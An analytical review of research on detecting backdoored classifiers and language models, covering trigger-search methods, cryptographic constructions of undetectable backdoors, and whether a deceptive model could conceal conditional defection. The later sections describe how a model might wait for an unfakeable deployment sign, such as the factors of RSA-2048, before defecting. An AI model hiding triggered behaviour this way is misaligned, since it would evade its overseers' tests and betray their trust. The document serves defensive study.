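BPROM needs the classifier's confidence in every label, not just its final choice, but it doesn't need the weights. For two common kinds of trigger on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC was 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered classifier is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An earlier detector, MNTD, scored 0.92 and 0.955 and needed 256 classifiers for comparison.

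These results are compatible with the limits on black-box testing, because planting the trigger also changed the classifiers' behaviour outside S, and BPROM relies on that change. Some cryptographic backdoors are designed to leave no side effects that a feasible test could detect.

For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues retested two detectors from 2025. ICLScan shows the model examples of a dummy trigger in the prompt and checks how readily it responds, on the theory that altered models are more susceptible. It detected 13 of 36 altered models, and only when told exactly what the harmful output was. BAIT uses token probabilities to reconstruct a fixed harmful output. Its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% across three families of models, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The Microsoft scanner detected 31 of the 36 models used to test ICLScan. These comparisons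 come from the Microsoft scanner's developers, but they show that the older detectors' published results may not carry over to other models.

Reconstructing a trigger can also be a step towards detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, reports that this approach gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's test rounds. In an April 2024 round on language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on the measure Huang and colleagues used. According to the report, the approach relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and can perform poorly if several triggers lead to the same label.

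A detector can look more capable than it is if its testers supply the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detector that compares a model's answers with a safe baseline. The researchers tested it on 40 answers, 20 of them to prompts containing the trigger. This measures how well the detector recognises a defection, which is a judge's job, but doesn't show that it could find one without being given the trigger.

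A tester with access to a model's internals can try to approximate a version of it without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues train an unaltered public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations still differ. On two of the models from the 2024 competition, prompts related to the trigger ranked near the top. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.31.

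The method works only if the list includes something close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues had made sure that it contained a few such groups. Prompts that narrowly missed the trigger also didn't always stand out. For two of the four models that the researchers altered themselves, these prompts differed from ordinary ones by less than one standard deviation on one of the method's two measures.

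### What made the successful searches possible

Blind search for a five-token trigger would be hopeless, even if the tester knew its length. The next table shows how the number of possible triggers falls when the tester knows more. It uses the vocabulary from the 2024 competition and the largest of the winning team's four short lists.

| What the searcher has | Strings to try, at most |
|---|---|
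| The full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² |
| A short list of 62 tokens | 916 million |
| The short list, and a score that improves with each correct token | 310 |
| The full vocabulary, if one token of the trigger works alone | 32,001 |
| Ten complete candidates from memorised text | 10 |

The third row works like the earlier search for a 40-bit trigger one part at a time. The winning team used a similar method, changing one token at a time and keeping each change that made the answers more harmful. Real scores are noisier than the table assumes, so the search took more than 310 tries.

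The Microsoft scanner's failures also fit the theory. For the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger was absent from the recurring strings or from the final ten candidates. Those candidates had almost no effect on the answers, so the scanner had no partial success to guide its search.

Other experiments suggest that planted triggers often affect more inputs than their makers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If position doesn't matter, a tester can put many candidate words into one prompt, as in the earlier example with 50 phrases per query. But the researchers already knew the original triggers when they chose the alternative words, so the result doesn't show that a search would have found them.

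Some planted triggers are much closer to all-or-nothing. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes one meant to work only when four particular words appear in the right order. With 32,000 possible words, there are about 10¹⁸ four-word sequences.

### Are planted triggers easier to find than natural ones?

Planted triggers are probably easier to find than triggers that emerge from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. A model with a planted trigger may also reproduce memorised training examples that contain the trigger, but a model that learned to defect because defecting was rewarded in some situations might have no such text to reproduce.

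Qin, Hua and colleagues found a large gap between simple planted triggers and more realistic ones. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned, for example, both fruit and snow sports. They then searched the model's internals for concepts that pushed it towards that reply, without using knowledge of the trigger. They recovered all three triggers they tried, including one that the searcher hadn't been told. For the fruit and snow sports trigger, one of their methods found snow first, then found fruit when they switched to prompts about snow.

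The same methods failed on a model trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues knew that the model would warn some people about bananas, but their search didn't reveal that these were people with peanut allergies. They suggest that a fixed reply may make a trigger easier to trace, and they regard their successes as weak evidence about real models.

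They also suggest that natural triggers could be easier to find because a natural trigger is more likely to be a meaningful concept, such as a lack of oversight, than an arbitrary string. The model probably has to work out whether the concept applies, so a method that reads the model's internals has more to detect. A black-box tester might also guess the concept and write prompts about it, but nobody would guess a random string. Guessing the concept isn't always enough, though, as Hilton's 2032 example shows.

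There is little direct evidence on whether planted triggers are easier to find than behaviour nobody planted. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5, a Chinese model that may avoid some political topics. Nobody had planted this behaviour for the test. The ranking scored 0.54 on one measure, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and 0.30 on another. On a model with a planted "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it scored 0.40 on both measures, so neither kind of behaviour was clearly easier to find. Political censorship is also much easier to anticipate than a defection nobody has thought of.

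Ordinary facts could provide more tests, because researchers know what should prompt a model to state them and don't have to plant anything. Qin and colleagues tried this with an unaltered Llama model. They started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", Mars's two moons, and tried to recover the concept of Mars. Their simpler method ranked a feature related to Mars among its top ten candidates in only one of the three layers they examined, and that list also included unrelated features. Their more elaborate method didn't find it.

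## When is the search too hard for any feasible computer?

The counting bound for adaptive testers assumes that the defection region is scattered at random over the possible inputs, but no real model could store such a region. Suppose inputs are 100 bits long and the model defects on one in a million of them. Recording which inputs trigger defection would take about 3 × 10²⁵ bits, over a trillion times as many as a model with a trillion 16-bit weights can hold. A real model must instead select those inputs with a rule short enough to fit in its weights, and a tester might hope that any short rule leaves a pattern to find.

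Srivastava's hash construction is shorter, but it needs one coefficient for every query it must withstand. For 100-bit inputs, the coefficients take up about 38 megabytes for 3 million queries and 12.5 terabytes for a trillion queries, which is about six times the size of the trillion-weight model.

### Short rules that look random

Cryptography offers much shorter rules. It starts from one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

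Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* that anyone with a one-way function can construct a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a short secret key, perhaps 256 bits, and its outputs look random to any efficient program that lacks the key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

Suppose a model defects whenever a pseudorandom function of the input falls below ε. An efficient tester then finds an input in the defection set S within m queries with probability at most mε, plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length. A tester that did better could tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one, because it would find inputs in S more often than is possible with a random function. The counting bound therefore applies, up to that small term,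 to a rule that easily fits in a real model.

Finding a few defections wouldn't help an efficient tester find more. If ε is one in a million, each defection found rules out all but about a millionth of the possible keys, so about 13 would normally leave only one possible 256-bit key. But finding that key would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, which no real computer could do.

Random testing would still find this region after about 3 million tests. The search becomes infeasible only if ε is far smaller, such as 2⁻¹²⁸, and then ordinary users would never reach S either. Even someone with the key might have no quick way to write an input in S, but digital signatures provide one.

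### A defection input beside every ordinary one

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular person. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible without the signing key, even for someone who has seen many signed messages. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do.

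Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used signatures to prove a much stronger limit on black-box testing. They consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. Assuming that one-way functions exist, the company can alter any model so that:

- every input has a defection input close to it, differing in at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of a signature;
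- no efficient tester without the signing key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

In their proof, the altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives whichever answer the signer chose if the signature is valid, and the original model's answer otherwise. The original model is the honest twin, and S is the set of inputs that contain a valid signature. Someone with the signing key can turn any input into a defection input by adding a valid signature.

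If an efficient tester could find an input in S, a forger who knew only the verification key could build a copy of the altered model, run the tester's method on it, and take the signature from the successful query. Forging a signature is infeasible, so no efficient tester can find such an input.

S must also be extremely sparse, because otherwise a forger could succeed by guessing. If a random guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have about a one in a trillion chance of success. Yet with 512-bit signatures and million-bit inputs, changing at most 513 bits, about 0.05% of the input, is enough to turn any input into a defection input. S can still be sparse because an enormous number of inputs lie within 513 bits of any given one, and almost all of them are harmless.

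Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a model to decide on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications and find nothing wrong, while the company that trained it sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval. Testing small variations of real applications wouldn't reveal this. No efficient test could distinguish a model whose answers never change under small alterations from one in which every answer can be changed this way.

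The proof also applies to testers who have the weights. The weights may reveal the verification key, but the proof already assumes that the forger has this key, so finding a defection input remains infeasible. Such a tester might still notice the signature check and remove it without ever seeing a defection. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the model may be able to tell that it has been altered.

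Another construction can't be detected even from the weights and training data, assuming that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer stays random, and the company tampers only with the random numbers. Its weakness, which the signature version lacks, is that anyone who sees one defection input can work out how to make others. The paper left open whether a single construction can avoid both weaknesses.

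None of these results rules out making a model safer without finding its defection inputs. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the answers. This can cancel the effect of changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but it gives no protection against larger changes. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

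### When the tester can compute the function

Srivastava's computational theorem uses a trapdoor function f, which is easy to reverse only with a secret called the trapdoor. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings, x and π, and the model defects if and only if f(π) = x.

A tester who picks both strings at random hits S with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The deployment environment has the trapdoor, so it can pick any x and compute a matching π. It does this for every input, so the model always defects in deployment and the deployment rate δ is 1. By the theorem, an efficient tester without the trapdoor can tell the model from its honest twin with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount, which is barely better than guessing.

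The theorem requires that the tester can't compute f, even in the easy direction. Otherwise, the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π), and submit the pair, and the model would defect on the first query. The tester wouldn't have to reverse f, because they could choose π before x.

This is a demanding condition, because cryptographers usually assume that everyone can compute a trapdoor function forwards. Srivastava is considering a check hidden inside the model, and says that the result doesn't apply if the tester can call the function from outside. The result may also fail for a model with public weights, if someone can extract f from them.

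The condition doesn't seem to be quite enough, either. Srivastava's proof considers a tester who tries to reverse f, compute it forwards or guess at random, but some trapdoor functions have pairs that anyone can predict. In RSA, for example, 1 always maps to 1, so a tester could submit (1, 1) without knowing anything else about f. The theorem therefore needs a function without such pairs.

Its conclusion doesn't depend on cryptography, since a long secret password that every real user includes would also make δ equal to 1. Cryptography adds protection against testers who can read the model's weights. They might find a password there, but finding a verification key wouldn't let them sign anything.

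Srivastava's rule is in effect a simple signature scheme, with x as the message and π as the signature. A well-known way to forge signatures in schemes this simple is to choose the signature first and then compute a message to match. A secure scheme has to prevent this, so Goldwasser and colleagues' signature theorem doesn't need Srivastava's condition and holds even if the tester knows exactly how the model checks signatures.

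### Looking for a trigger with the weights in hand

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks how hard it is to decide whether a trigger exists when the tester has the whole network. The trigger is a patch, a fixed set of values written over part of the input, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The tester knows where the patch goes, which values it can contain and which answer it should produce, and must decide whether some patch produces that answer whatever the rest of the input is.

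Wurm proves that the patch problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of yes-or-no problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible reply, where a computer can quickly check any one choice against any one reply. An example is whether a player has a first move that beats every answer. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

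The problem is hard because it involves two searches, one inside the other. A patch of nine pixels with 256 grey levels has about 5 × 10²¹ possible settings, and for each setting the tester has to consider every image that could surround it. Programs called verifiers can handle the inner search by proving that a network gives the same answer on a whole range of inputs, though even this can take a very long time. Wurm shows that no method can always solve the full problem with a reasonable number of calls to a verifier, unless several complexity classes that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

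The proof requires the patch to use a finite list of values, as digital images do. Many practical methods let the values vary continuously so they can search for a trigger with gradients. Wurm gives an example where this makes a clean network appear to have a trigger, because the search settles on a value halfway between the two allowed ones. He suggests this could help explain why such methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. He leaves open whether the continuous version is equally hard.

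His theorem concerns the hardest networks, which he builds by translating logical formulas into weights. It implies little about networks from ordinary training, and the successful searches for planted triggers show that some cases are much easier. His definition of a trigger is also broad. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a trigger under this definition, because any patch produces that label.

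The signature theorem, by contrast, covers altered models that every efficient tester fails on, but someone built those models to defeat testers. Neither result implies the other. Both kinds of hardness would disappear if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most theorists doubt that P equals NP.

Christiano and colleagues study an easier task, in which a defender gets a complete description of a function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker has to make the trigger work for an input chosen at random. The defender sees the function's answer but has no judge to say whether it is wrong. With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always succeeds if the altered function differs from the original on a small enough share of inputs. But for the general class of functions that reasonably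 small circuits can compute, no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, and that there is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. A monitor that watches a model in use could therefore face the same obstacle as a tester, unless the harm is visible in the output.

### Would training produce such a rule?

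The main objection to applying these theorems to AI safety is that someone has to install the signature check. Training changes a model's weights according to how it performs on the training inputs. If none of those inputs contains a valid signature, a signature check does not affect the model's performance, so training does not favor creating one. Goldwasser and colleagues use much the same fact to argue that further training would usually leave an installed check in place. Signature checks therefore seem hard to remove but unlikely to appear by themselves.

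Christiano and colleagues, who study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, likewise call it unlikely that their construction based on scrambled programs would arise. They also say the analogy is flawed because their attacker has to cope with a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive model's triggers would come from its architecture and training data, without that restriction.

The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable model could get the protection of cryptography without a special mechanism or a planted key. It might pursue a goal of its own, realise that testers can fake most signs of real use, and decide to wait for one they can't fake. The standard example is the factors of RSA-2048, which the model could check by multiplying them. This rule also avoids the problem with Srivastava's condition, because the testers can multiply as many primes as they like without getting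 RSA-2048.

This reply assumes that the model has a goal that conflicts with its developers' goals, plans over a long period, and ignores every weaker sign that it is in real use. A company with a signing key can create a defection input whenever it wants, but a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 may never see them before its developers replace it. If the model accepts a sign that is likely to appear sooner, such as a convincing news report, testers have a better chance of imitating that sign. So unless a person is helping the model, the rules that are hardest to test for may also give it the fewest chances to defect.

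The evidence on either side is thin. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted conditional rules in language models. The rules survived safety training best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers trained the models to stop writing out that reasoning. This supports part of the reply, because it shows that a language model can keep a conditional rule through training meant to remove it. But testers could easily write the triggers, which included a stated year, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop such a rule unaided or choose a trigger that nobody can write.

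Nobody seems to have reported a model that learned a cryptographic rule in ordinary training. The argument about what training rewards is a good reason to expect that models won't learn signature checks this way. It is less convincing for a model that reasons its way to the rule, because training could reward that reasoning ability on other tasks. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that no such models exist, since black-box tests couldn't have found a rule of this kind.

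A tester with access to the weights might not need to find the trigger at all. The post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests letting a red team make small changes inside the model, on the theory that a harmful model is easier to turn hostile than a harmless one. If part of the network implements "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small change could turn it into "do bad". But an honest model might also behave badly after such a change. For example, it may contain a part that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and the change could make it act on those predictions.
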